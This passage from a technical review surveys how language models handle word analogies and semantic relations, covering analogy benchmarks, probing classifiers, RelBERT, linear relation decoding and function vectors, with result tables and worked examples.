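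The scores above for the UNIT sets, SCAN and E-KAR come from models of 2019 or earlier. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions on several kinds of analogy problem. For analogies between words, they used the multiple-choice UCLA Verbal Analogy Test and compared the model with 57 people. They concluded that GPT-3 could solve a broad range of analogy problems without training on them, and early tests suggested that GPT-4 did even better.

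A member of the team wrote in The Psychologist that the results ranged from somewhat below the average for college students to somewhat above it. Problems that were hard for people were also hard for the model, as in the UNIT sets. Johnson and colleagues report that people did better than GPT-3 on analogies between distant subjects, and that GPT-3 did better on the "kind of" relation than on relations about function or cause.

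In 2023, an early version of the study by Johnson and colleagues found that six models did about as well on the Dutch children's analogies as children aged 7 to 12. In the 2025 version, the models that came close to adults were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o.

That version also has a better test of whether the models use the example pair. The models could solve many of the questions from the third word alone (see the previous section), and adults got 57% right in the same way. The researchers therefore took the questions each model got wrong with the third word alone and checked whether it could solve them with the full analogy.

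| Model | All questions, full analogy | All questions, third word only | Full analogy, questions missed with the third word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% |
| RobBERT | 56% | 29% | 51% |
| GPT-3 | 55% | 31% | 47% |

The last column is good evidence that the example pair matters. A model that ignored it would repeat its mistakes or, at best, guess and score 20%, and even GPT-3 scored much higher than that. Children also found these questions hard. On the 343 that Claude had missed, 12-year-olds scored 44% and 7-year-olds scored 15%, which is below chance, presumably because the younger children picked tempting wrong answers.

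But the example pair might help a model that hasn't identified the exact relation. Given horse:stable, a model could infer that the answer should be a building, and "chicken coop" may be the only building among the answer choices. The Dutch questions don't rule out this kind of type matching.

### Fifteen thousand questions

To make a much larger test with more relations, Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgePrompts*, compiled 15,000 multiple-choice questions, most with five options, covering 236 relations. About 14,000 came from analogies that other researchers had generated automatically from two public databases, ConceptNet and Wikidata, and about 1,000 came from older sets, including the SAT. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the strongest of the nine models they tested.

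With a plain question, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 45.7% right. Its accuracy was lower when the prompt added one solved example (31.8%) or facts from the databases and a dictionary (about 38%). It rose to 55.3% when the prompt named the relation in the example pair and described how people solve analogies. As with E-KAR, stating the relation helped, but the model still got nearly half of the questions wrong.

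The scores were lowest on some of the most basic relations. These are GPT-3.5-Turbo's results on the five most common ones, with the relation named in the prompt:

| Relation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Part of | 27.2% |
| Is a | 31.3% |
| At location | 32.2% |
| Follows | 35.1% |
| Producer | 53.2% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo thus did little better than chance on "part of", even though the prompt named the relation. This result fits the errors on E-KAR and the low scores for hypernymy and meronymy in BATS. But flaws in the questions may also have lowered the score. The wrong options only have to come from a different relation in the databases, and some relations overlap. For instance, "is a", "subclass of" and "type of" are separate relations in the set, so a question about one could offer a pair from another that is just as good an answer. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues did not compare the models with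 people, which would have shown whether the questions have clear answers.

Some of the other scores don't measure skill at solving analogies. The researchers counted a reply as correct only if it exactly matched the expected option. GPT-2 got 7.2% right after seeing five solved examples, and CodeT5, a model for computer code, got 0%. Random guessing would score about 20%, so these models must often have replied in the wrong format.

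### Where the sets no longer separate models

A test can rank models only while they make enough different mistakes. The Google set stopped being useful for this early, since fastText already scored 96.6%. On the Dutch analogies, the three best models of 2025 are within two points of each other, which could easily be due to chance with 855 questions. Das and Balke found that GPT-4 already scored well above people on the SAT.

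There are fewer results for newer models. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, note that the literature had no systematic assessment of systems such as GPT-5.2 on analogies and metaphors. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on open-ended analogies, but they measured how good people found the answers, not accuracy at different difficulty levels. Older models' low scores on SCAN, E-KAR and the 15,000 questions are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do on them.

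### Remembered questions

A high score on an old set may also reflect memorization. The SAT questions have circulated since 2003, and the UNIT questions are on a public website, so the training data of a model trained on much of the web may include both the questions and their answers. Exam questions are designed to have one best answer, and a model that has memorized it doesn't need to compare the pairs.

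The older models' low scores are some evidence that they had not memorised the tests. GPT-3 should have scored far above 53.7% on the SAT set if it had memorised it, and RoBERTa should not have missed grade 4 questions if it had memorised those. GPT-4's high SAT score is harder to interpret, because it could come from a better grasp of relations, a better memory of the test, or both.

Most of the 15,000 questions from Wijesiriwardene and colleagues are new, but their word pairs come from public databases, so a model may still have memorised the pairs. The Dutch analogies are probably less familiar to the models, since they come from a children's learning game that launched in 2020. The best models did well on them, which makes it less likely that memorised questions explain all of the models' success.

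Most of the work on new and altered questions has used strings of letters instead of words. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m, because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. Webb and colleagues wrote a new set of these problems in 2022, and GPT-3 did better than the 57 students who tried them. *Response* (2023), a reply to their paper, reported that GPT-3 failed on even the easiest variants of the problems.

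The dispute then turned to alphabets in an unfamiliar order. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, recount that in 2024 Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 problems with such alphabets, and that the models' accuracy fell sharply while people still did well. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, similarly found that children and adults could transfer the task to Greek letters and a list of symbols, but the models tested could not.

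In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the scrambled alphabet also tests other skills, such as counting positions in an unfamiliar list. Models did better when they could run code to count.

Results from newer models have largely made this argument outdated. Long and colleagues gave five models 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. In half the problems the letters were next to each other in the new order, and in the other half two places apart.

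| Model | One place apart | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People scored 51.5% on the harder version in an earlier study. The best model is nearly perfect on problems it is very unlikely to have memorised, but the weakest model scores lower than people when the spacing changes.

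These results are better evidence about reasoning than about relational knowledge. The relation in a letter-string problem is the order of the letters, which the model can read from the alphabet it is given. A model could solve every one of these problems without knowing that a wheel is part of a car, and a model that makes mistakes with a scrambled alphabet may still know thousands of facts about parts and wholes. The 2022 study included a few problems that depended more on word meaning, in which the model had to apply a change in a letter string to a series such as cold, cool, warm. GPT-3 did well on these overall, but less consistently across the types of change.

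A comparable test for word relations would replace the example pair in an exam question with another pair that has the same relation. If a model chose the right option after word:language but not after letter:alphabet, it would probably be relying on something specific to the original question. Replacing the answer pair as well would prevent the model from answering by remembering the original option. Invented facts would still be a stricter test, because the new pairs would consist of real words that occur together in text.

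## Training a classifier or an embedding to recognise relations

Most of the tests so far use a model without further training. Researchers can also train the model itself, or a small classifier that takes the model's vectors as input (a probing classifier), on labelled examples of a relation and then check whether it recognises new pairs. This often raises scores a great deal, but it is hard to tell whether the model had already learned the relation or the labelled examples taught it. For instance, RoBERTa's accuracy on the SAT questions rises from about 41% to about 70% after training on a list of word pairs, and researchers disagree about what the gain shows.

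### Learning the word instead of the relation

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to detect hypernymy. The true pairs include cat:animal, horse:animal and cow:animal, and the false ones include cat:bowl and horse:saddle. The classifier can get all of these right by accepting any pair that ends in "animal". It will then correctly accept sheep:animal in a test, but it will also wrongly accept banana:animal.

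In 2015, Omer Levy and others found that classifiers trained on static vectors mostly learned which words make typical hypernyms, a problem they called lexical memorisation. The classifiers also accepted many mismatched pairs that joined the head of one true pair to the tail of another.

Part of the trouble is mathematical. The simplest classifiers multiply each number in the input by a weight and add up the results. The input may be the two word vectors side by side or the offset between them, but in both cases the score splits into a part for the head and a part for the tail:

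score(head, tail) = f(head) + g(tail)

Suppose a classifier scores a pair by adding f(first word) to g(second word), and accepts pairs that score above zero. If it accepts robin:bird and hammer:tool, then f(robin) + g(bird) + f(hammer) + g(tool) must be positive. If it also rejects robin:tool and hammer:bird, the same sum must be zero or less. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights classifies all four pairs correctly. Such a classifier can learn that "bird" and "tool" are categories, but not which words belong to which. A neural network with a hidden layer doesn't have this limit, though it still has to learn from the examples how to combine the two words.

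Vylomova and colleagues, who assembled the DiffVec pairs, tested in 2016 how well classifiers could sort offsets by relation. When the classifiers chose from a fixed list of relations, they did well on a broad range of them, including for words that were not in the training data. But when the test included random word pairs, the classifiers labelled many of these as related. Adding reversed and shuffled pairs to the training data as false examples made the classifiers much more selective.

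Subtracting one word's vector from the other may contribute little. The 2025 journal version of *RelBERT* reports results for a network with one hidden layer on several collections of labelled word pairs. On three of them, its F1 scores were 86.3, 91.5 and 94.4 with GloVe offsets as input, and 86.5, 93.3 and 94.9 with the two vectors side by side. On CogALexV, a harder collection, the offsets scored 70.8. About 72% of its test pairs are unrelated words, so a classifier that always answered "unrelated" would have done just as well.

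Memorisation is also hard to prevent. Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, took pairs of hypernyms and hyponyms from WordNet and trained a network to tell which word was the hypernym. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, word2vec vectors scored 0.92 and GloVe vectors 0.93. To stop the network from memorising which words are usually hypernyms, the researchers included every pair in both orders. However, the network could still learn that "animal" is the hypernym in either position, because words in the 25,000 held-out test pairs may also have appeared in the training pairs.

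Klubička and Kelleher also trained the network on random vectors, and it scored 0.50, so it wasn't exploiting an imbalance in the labels. This result would rule out memorisation only if each word had kept the same random vector throughout, because a network can memorise a fixed random vector about as easily as a real one. The score of exactly 0.50 suggests that each word got a new vector every time it appeared.

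Cao and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues, who wrote the singular and plural prompts for BERT, trained a network with one hidden layer to judge from BERT's vectors whether two words stand in the hypernymy relation, using 576 pairs. Accuracy was above 0.90 when only the hypernym was new to the network, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were new. Whether a robin is a bird doesn't depend on which words a classifier has seen before, so familiarity with individual words must explain most of the higher score.

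The lower score is weaker evidence that BERT lacks the relation. The network had only a few hundred pairs from which to learn how to combine two vectors of several hundred numbers each, so it might have failed even if BERT's vectors contained the information.

### Six relations and no shared words

In their 2026 study of relation geometry, Cao and colleagues used far more data and a classifier that multiplies the two vectors together. If h is the vector for the head and t the vector for the tail, each relation r has its own table of weights W and a bilinear score:

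score for r = hᵀ W t

This multiplies every number in h by every number in t, weights each product and adds up the results. It can solve the problem of the robin and the hammer. Suppose robin and bird both have the vector (1, 0), hammer and tool both have (0, 1), and W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two true pairs then score 1 and the two mismatched pairs score 0.

The score can also depend on the order of the two words. Suppose instead that the first number measures how specific a word is and the second how general, so that robin is (1, 0) and bird is (0, 1). If the only non-zero weight is 1 and it multiplies the head's first number by the tail's second, robin:bird scores 1 and bird:robin scores 0.

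The classifier computes a score for each of six relations and for "unrelated", and picks the highest. The researchers took their vectors from SemCor, a collection of mid-20th-century American texts in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word. This allowed them to include nouns with several senses, which Ravichander and colleagues had left out. They took several precautions:

- No word in a test pair appears in any training pair. If body:leg is in the training data, the test data can't include "bodies" or "legs".
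- The two words of a pair come from different sentences, so the model never processes them together.
- Each pair appears in only one order, and the training data include only direct hypernyms, such as robin:bird and bird:animal. The classifier therefore gets no examples of how relations reverse or form chains.
- The researchers trained the same classifier on random vectors and subtracted its score from the real one.

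Subtracting the random vectors' score matters because a classifier can do fairly well just by learning how common each relation is. Llama's raw F1 score on hypernymy was 0.49 and its reported score is 0.25, so the random vectors must have scored about 0.24.

The study compared fastText with three language models. ModernBERT is a masked model with 395 million parameters. LLaDA and Llama 3.1 each have 8 billion. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which predicts hidden words from both sides as a masked model does, and Llama is a causal model. These are the F1 scores after subtraction:

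| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonymy | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Meronymy | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Llama did best on the four relations that have a direction, but even its scores were low. All four models did best on unrelated pairs, so their vectors are better at showing whether two nouns are related than how they are related. The low scores on synonymy are surprising, because if words with similar contexts have similar meanings, synonyms should be easy to recognise. One reason may be that the researchers removed the easiest synonym pairs, in which both words are forms of the same noun.

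Subtracting the random vectors' score also makes common relations look slightly worse. The random vectors scored about 0.24 on hypernymy, so the highest possible score there is about 0.76, compared with about 0.95 for holonymy. Llama scores higher on holonymy than on hypernymy, but the difference disappears if each score is divided by its maximum.

To test direction, the researchers gave the classifier each pair in both orders. It had to answer "hypernymy" for one order and "hyponymy" for the other, or give the same answer twice for synonyms and antonyms. Llama again had the highest scores after subtraction, but only 0.18 for hypernymy, 0.17 for hyponymy and 0.07 for each of the part relations. Its raw score on hypernymy was 0.25, about what a classifier would score if it got each order right half the time, independently of the other.

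On chains such as robin:animal, Llama's score stayed above 0.10 for two to six steps and fell below zero at nine. FastText's average score was negative for both hypernymy and hyponymy, so it did worse than random vectors.

Cao and colleagues also measured how much the classifier relied on the word itself and how much on the sentence around it. They removed the word by hiding it from the model, and removed the context by changing the attention mechanism so that each word's vector drew on all the other words equally or on none of them. Llama's hypernymy score fell by 0.17 without the word and by 0.06 without the context. ModernBERT's fell by 0.11 and 0.15, and LLaDA's by 0.12 and 0.17. The word therefore mattered more for Llama, the causal model, and the context mattered more for the other two. One passage in the paper mistakenly states the reverse, but its tables and abstract agree with the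 result given here.

Earlier studies with looser designs had found more evidence of such relations. According to Cao and colleagues, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) could predict how far apart two words lie in WordNet's tree from about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors, but only for words in the same sentence. Lin and Ng reported in 2022 that when a classifier got both steps of a hypernym chain right, it also got the whole chain right about 80% of the time. But their training data included chains as well as direct pairs, so the classifier could have learned transitivity from the examples.

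The low scores in the 2026 study are good evidence that these models don't place a noun's related words in distinct regions that hold for any noun. They are weaker evidence about what a model can do when it is given both words together. The main results also come from each model's last layer, and the classifier could find only regions with flat boundaries. The amount of data also varied by relation, with 3,571 pairs of word senses for hypernymy but only 137 for antonymy.

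A relation may have a consistent form only within a subject. According to Cao and colleagues, Proietti and Lenci looked in 2025 for a single "part of" direction in Llama 2, meaning a vector that lines up with the offsets of true pairs of parts and wholes but not with those of false pairs. Using about 1,000 true pairs and some false ones, Proietti and Lenci found such a vector only for certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals. This fits the argument by Winston and colleagues that "part of" covers several relations, and it resembles Nava and Wyart's finding that each branch of a hypernym tree has its own components. A classifier trained on all parts and wholes at once would have trouble with a relation like this.

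### RelBERT

*Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) introduced RelBERT, and the paper *RelBERT* extended the work. The model reads both words of a pair in one sentence, and training changes the model itself. The goal is to give each pair a single vector, so that pairs with similar relations have similar vectors.

The researchers put the two words into a template such as "Today, I finally discovered the relation between [word 1] and [word 2]", followed by a phrase with a blank for the relation. They run the sentence through RoBERTa and average its output vectors, leaving out the one for the blank, to get a vector for the pair.

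The training data come from a 2012 competition, SemEval Task 2, and cover 79 detailed relations in ten broad categories, including hypernymy, meronymy and cause. Each relation has about 40 word pairs, and people had rated how typical each pair was of its relation. The researchers used the ten most typical pairs of each relation as positive examples and the ten least typical as negative ones, and kept a fifth of the pairs for validation.

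Training is contrastive: it pulls the vectors of pairs with the same relation together and pushes others apart. For a pair a, another pair p with the same relation and a set of negative pairs n, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / ( exp(cos(a, p)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(a, n)/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant, set to 0.5. Suppose a is cat:kitten, p is dog:puppy, and the negative pairs are cat:mouse and car:wheel. If the cosine is 0.6 with dog:puppy, 0.6 with cat:mouse and 0.2 with car:wheel, the loss is 0.90. If training raises the first to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.1 and 0, the loss drops to 0.31.

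RelBERT answers an analogy question by picking the option whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the example pair's vector. It is not trained on the questions. The table compares its accuracy on the SAT questions with that of other methods.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, better of two prompts | 79.6% |
| RelBERT, large | 73.3% |
| GPT-4, worse of two prompts | 62.5% |
| RelBERT, base | 59.9% |
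| Turney's count-based method | 56.4% |
| fastText | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, no further training | 40.6% |

The 73.3% is probably slightly inflated by luck. When the researchers repeated the training three times with smaller batches and different random seeds, the large model averaged 69.5%. This is still far above RoBERTa's score without the training. RelBERT is also a small model, with about 350 million parameters.

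The wording of the template mattered little. The researchers replaced "the relation" with unrelated phrases such as "Abraham Lincoln", and after training, the base model scored 59.9% on the SAT questions with either wording. So it must be the training examples, rather than the wording, that direct the model to compare relations.

### Which control would settle the question

In the 2021 paper, the researchers tested whether RelBERT draws on what RoBERTa already knew or learns relations from its training pairs. They removed the category that includes hypernymy from the training data, then tested the model on hypernymy. Its F1 scores on five collections of labelled pairs changed by between −1.5 and +5.0 points. They concluded that RelBERT can generalise to relations it hasn't seen, and that most of its knowledge comes from RoBERTa.

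To sort pairs by relation, the researchers trained a second classifier on RelBERT's vectors. Its labelled training pairs included between 255 and 3,048 examples of hypernymy, which had been missing from the previous stage of training. The test therefore doesn't show that the system can recognise a relation without training examples of it. The result does show that the vectors still carry information a classifier can use, but GloVe vectors also support high scores on some of these collections.

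The 2025 version repeated the test for more relations. The table shows F1 scores for the base model on the two collections that cover all four listed relations.

| Relation | CogALexV, full training | CogALexV, relation removed | EVALution, full training | EVALution, relation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 68.2 | 60.5 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Hypernymy | 59.3 | 56.2 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Meronymy | 64.5 | 70.3 | 68.8 | 64.5 |
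| Synonymy | 45.4 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 37.5 |

Six of the eight scores fell, most by a few points. *RelBERT* describes the losses as at most a few percentage points, but the antonymy score on CogALexV fell by nearly eight.

Analogy questions give a cleaner test of transfer because they need no second classifier. The SemEval data contain no grammatical forms and no names of people or places, yet the large RelBERT model correctly answered 90.0% of the BATS questions on word forms and 71.3% of those on encyclopedic facts. FastText offsets, with no training on relations, scored 88.5% and 71.6%. On the dictionary relations, the kind RelBERT trained on, RelBERT scored 72.4% and fastText 34.0%. So RelBERT's advantage on BATS is almost entirely on the kind of relations it was trained on. Pretraining still accounts for much of that advantage, since Flan-UL2, a larger model without the SemEval training,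 scored 60.2% on the dictionary relations.

The best evidence for transfer comes from T-REX, a set of questions about facts such as which politician belongs to which party. RelBERT scored 64.5%, compared with 36.1% for RoBERTa-large without the training and 23.0% for fastText. However, nearly all the wrong options come from other relations, so a model could rule out many of them by comparing the types of both words.

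Two other comparisons separate the effects of pretraining and further training more directly. After the same SemEval training, the base-sized RoBERTa scored 59.9% on the SAT questions, BERT 44.7% and ALBERT 40.4%, so the differences must come from the models. But RoBERTa scored only 46.8% when trained on pairs from T-REX, 44.9% on pairs from ConceptNet and 36.1% on pairs from NELL. The NELL score is no better than the 36.4% RoBERTa reached without further training. These scores should have been closer together if any training on relations could bring out knowledge RoBERTa already had. Both pretraining and the choice of training pairs therefore contribute, and the SemEval pairs probably help partly because they involve the kinds of distinction that SAT questions require.

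A stricter control would give the same training to a network that can't have learned relations beforehand, such as RoBERTa with random starting weights or a small trainable layer on top of fastText vectors. The test questions would share no words with the training pairs and cover only relations left out of training, and both networks would answer by cosine, with no second classifier. Any lead that pretrained RoBERTa kept over the control would then have to come from pretraining. That lead still wouldn't prove that RoBERTa represented the relations before the extra training, because pretraining might only have made them easier to learn from a few examples. Repeating the experiment with fewer and fewer training pairs would help separate these possibilities.

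The papers also suggest that RoBERTa must represent common relations such as hypernymy explicitly, although they don't say how. The results don't require this, because a model could infer how two words are related from the information it has about them, without storing the relation itself. That would also be compatible with the low scores in the 2026 study, where the model never processed the two words together.

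### Training on analogies

In *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?*, Petersen and van der Plas trained BERT to recognise whole analogies. They collected 4,930 of them, half true and half false, from the SAT and UNIT questions and from SCAN's scientific and metaphorical comparisons. Training made the offsets a − b and c − d more similar in direction when the analogy a:b::c:d was true, and less similar when it was false.

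They then tested the model on questions that psychologists had written for adults. None of the questions had been in the training data. Each offers a right answer and a wrong one. For tarantula:spider::bee:?, the right answer is "insect", and the wrong one is either "hive", which is closely associated with bees, or "yellow", which is less closely associated with them.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
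| People | about 84% |
| fastText, untrained | 70% |
| BERT, trained on offsets | 69% |
| BERT, untrained | 53% |
| BERT, trained as an ordinary classifier | 52% |
| Chance | 50% |

The researchers describe the trained model as approaching human performance, but it was 15 points behind, and fastText did as well with no training. One reason may be that the offset method suits fastText vectors better than BERT's. BERT's vectors tend to be similar to one another regardless of the words, so its offsets carried little usable information before training, and the model accepted most analogies, true or false.

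There are some signs that the training improved more than this. When the wrong answer was strongly associated with the third word, fastText's accuracy fell from 77% to 63%, while the trained BERT model's fell only from 70% to 68%. The BERT model also did slightly better than fastText when the two pairs came from distant subjects, at 62% to 58%. These groups of questions are small, though, and most of the gains within them were not statistically significant.

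The ordinary classifier read all four words at once and learned to output "analogy" or "not an analogy". It was right on 66% of held-out questions from the training collections, but did no better than guessing on the psychologists' questions. Testing a classifier only on data from the same collections it was trained on can therefore be misleading.

Shared words probably explain some of the good results on the held-out questions. About 63% of the analogies came from SCAN, where one comparison produces many analogies from the same few words. A test item might match "sun" and "planet" with "nucleus" and "electron" after the model had trained on an item matching "sun" and "gravity" with "nucleus" and "electromagnetism". The offset model's accuracy at telling true analogies from false ones rose from 52% to 82% on SCAN, but by only about 7 points on each of the exam sets.

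The training also made BERT's vectors for single words agree better with people's ratings of how similar words are. On SimLex-999, a standard set of such ratings, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.33, still below fastText's 0.44. This suggests that part of the gain on analogies came from a better overall arrangement of the word vectors, which would help with any test based on offsets.

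## Relations inside the hidden states of large models

Tests that score only a model's answers can't show how it arrived at them, because using the relation and using a shortcut can produce the same word. If a model's internal numbers are public, researchers can change some of them partway through the computation and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading a model and changing it

A causal model splits its input into tokens, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021). Each layer adds to every token's vector, and the vectors after each layer are called hidden states. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability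 for every possible next token. To complete "The capital of France is", the model therefore has to move information about France from the word "France" to the word "is".

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, applied probing classifiers like those in the previous section to each layer of a 28-layer Llama 3.2 model. Features of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two things were clearest in layers 8 to 12, and the validity of four-word analogies was clearest in layers 10 to 15. Some of the false analogies reversed only one pair, as in "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg", so a classifier had to compare the two pairs to reject them. In an 80-layer Llama model, the information about pairs and analogies peaked twice, around layers 12 to 16 and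 around layers 25 to 33.

A classifier can find information that the model never uses for its answer. Activation patching addresses this problem. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", then repeats the first run with the hidden state at "France" in one layer, such as layer 10, replaced by the one at "Japan". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the model was using what that hidden state contained. But patching a whole hidden state doesn't show how the model gets from the country to its capital, because the state carries everything the model has gathered about Japan.

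### Linear relation decoding

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether this step is simple. They took the hidden state s at the last token of the subject (the head, in the terms used here) from a middle layer, and the final vector o from which the model predicts the object (the tail). For a fixed relation, they approximated the model's computation as

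o ≈ W·s + b

where W is a table of weights and b is a fixed vector. Each relation has its own W and b, which stay the same for every subject.

A plain offset, as in the test on static embeddings, would be s + b, without W. To see what W adds, suppose that the first two numbers in a musician's hidden state encode the instrument and the last two encode the home country. Miles Davis is (1, 0, 1, 0), for trumpet and the United States, and Cat Stevens is (0, 1, 0, 1), for guitar and England. The W for "plays the instrument" can keep only the first two numbers, and the W for "comes from" can keep only the last two. Adding a fixed vector would leave both facts in the result.

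The researchers didn't train W on correct answers. They computed it from the model's own derivatives, which measure how much each number in o changes when one changes a number in s very slightly. If the model behaves almost linearly near a subject s₀, then

o ≈ o₀ + W·(s − s₀)

and b is o₀ − W·s₀. They averaged W and b over eight subjects. The resulting W was too weak, so they multiplied it by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. Because W comes from the model itself, this method largely avoids the doubt that surrounds trained classifiers, which may learn the relation from their training examples.

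They evaluated the approximation on subjects for which the model already gave the right answer. The first measure, faithfulness, is how often W·s + b leads to the same first token as the full model. The second, causality, tests whether W can be used to change the model's answer. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they used W in reverse to find the change in s that should turn the output for "trumpet" into the output for "guitar", added that change to the hidden state and let the model continue.

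| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives (large:largest) | 93% | 97% |
| Capitals | 84% | 94% |
| Sports that athletes play | 78% | 90% |
| People's occupations | 44% | 58% |

Faithfulness averaged 59% across the 47 relations and exceeded 60% for almost half of them. Causality averaged 81%. Using an offset without W did much worse, as did fitting a linear map to the same eight examples by ordinary regression. Applying the method to the subject's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, also worked poorly, so the early layers must add the facts that W reads out.

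The method failed on some relations that GPT-J had learned. GPT-J named the right chief executive for 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The worst results were for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly.

The high score on capitals is weak evidence that W separates "capital of" from "largest city in", because the test had only 24 countries and in many countries the capital is also the largest city.

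The same maps can also recover facts that are missing from a model's answer. The researchers gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top answer was true only 2% of the time, but applying W and b to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject gave the true answer 54% of the time.

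### Function vectors

Linear decoding needs a prompt that names or implies the relation. An analogy gives only an example pair, so the model has to infer the relation first. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the place where a model stores what it has inferred. They gave GPT-J lists of pairs such as hot:cold and big:small, followed by a new word, and proceeded as follows:

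1. They recorded the output of each of GPT-J's 448 attention heads at the last token and averaged it over many lists for the same relation.
2. They scrambled the lists, so that each word had a random partner and the examples no longer showed the relation.
3. They ran the model on the scrambled lists, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
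4. They repeated this for every head and many relations, chose the ten heads with the largest effect, and added up their average outputs for one relation.

The sum is the function vector for that relation. To test it, they added it to the last token's hidden state, about a third of the way through the layers, in a prompt with no useful examples. The next table shows the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals and translation into French. The average includes only words that the model gets right when the prompt contains ten proper examples.

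| Model | Word alone | Word alone, with vector | Scrambled examples | Scrambled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completes "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an antonym 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it, even though the correct completion is a synonym.

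Researchers insert a function vector by addition, but it is not an offset between words. If a single offset v turned every word into its antonym, then hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, so 2v = 0 and v would do nothing. The function vector for antonyms works in both directions because the later layers process it together with the word. Its effect drops sharply if researchers insert it in the late layers, where little processing remains. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure the model already has. The facts, such as which word is the opposite of "hot", must be elsewhere in the model.

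A function vector could still specify only the type of answer. For capitals, the instruction "answer with a city" might be enough, since the model could then choose the city most associated with the country. Todd and colleagues found that many function vectors do encode the likely answer words, but that this information alone isn't enough to rebuild a working vector. The result for antonyms is harder to explain by type, because "hot" and "cold" are the same type of word.

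### Do the vectors represent the relation itself?

Function vectors still work when the question is laid out differently, but less well, which suggests that they don't represent only the relation. Todd and colleagues tried their vectors on 20 other layouts of the examples. GPT-J's average accuracy on single words was 40.0%, compared with 6.2% without a vector and 57.5% for the original layout.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found that function vectors change when an open question becomes a multiple-choice one, so the vectors capture more than the concept. The researchers then searched for attention heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a concept, whatever the format. They found a small set of such heads for concepts such as antonymy, and could steer the model's answers with the resulting concept vectors.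 These heads can detect the right concept even when the model answers wrongly.

Opiełka and colleagues found no such stable vectors for "previous" and "next", which they call more abstract. The letter-string problems in the previous section on test sets rely on these relations. They link the missing vectors to the models' trouble solving such problems with new material. Their finding covers only vectors that a linear method can detect, so a model could still represent "next" in some other form.

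### Combining vectors to solve analogies

Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, trained function vectors further and then used them on analogies. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the vector so that inserting it made the right answer more likely, using only ten word pairs for many relations. On relatively simple tasks with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy was 5% without a vector, 54% with the original vectors and 87% with the trained ones.

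Pretraining must supply part of what a trained function vector does, though the training examples may also have taught it the relation. The vector has only a few thousand numbers, and starting training from a random vector gave worse results than starting from the one found in the model. The trained vectors also made GPT-J's hidden states agree better with people's judgements of which word pairs have similar relations. The correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on one set of judgements and from 0.61 to 0.83 on another.

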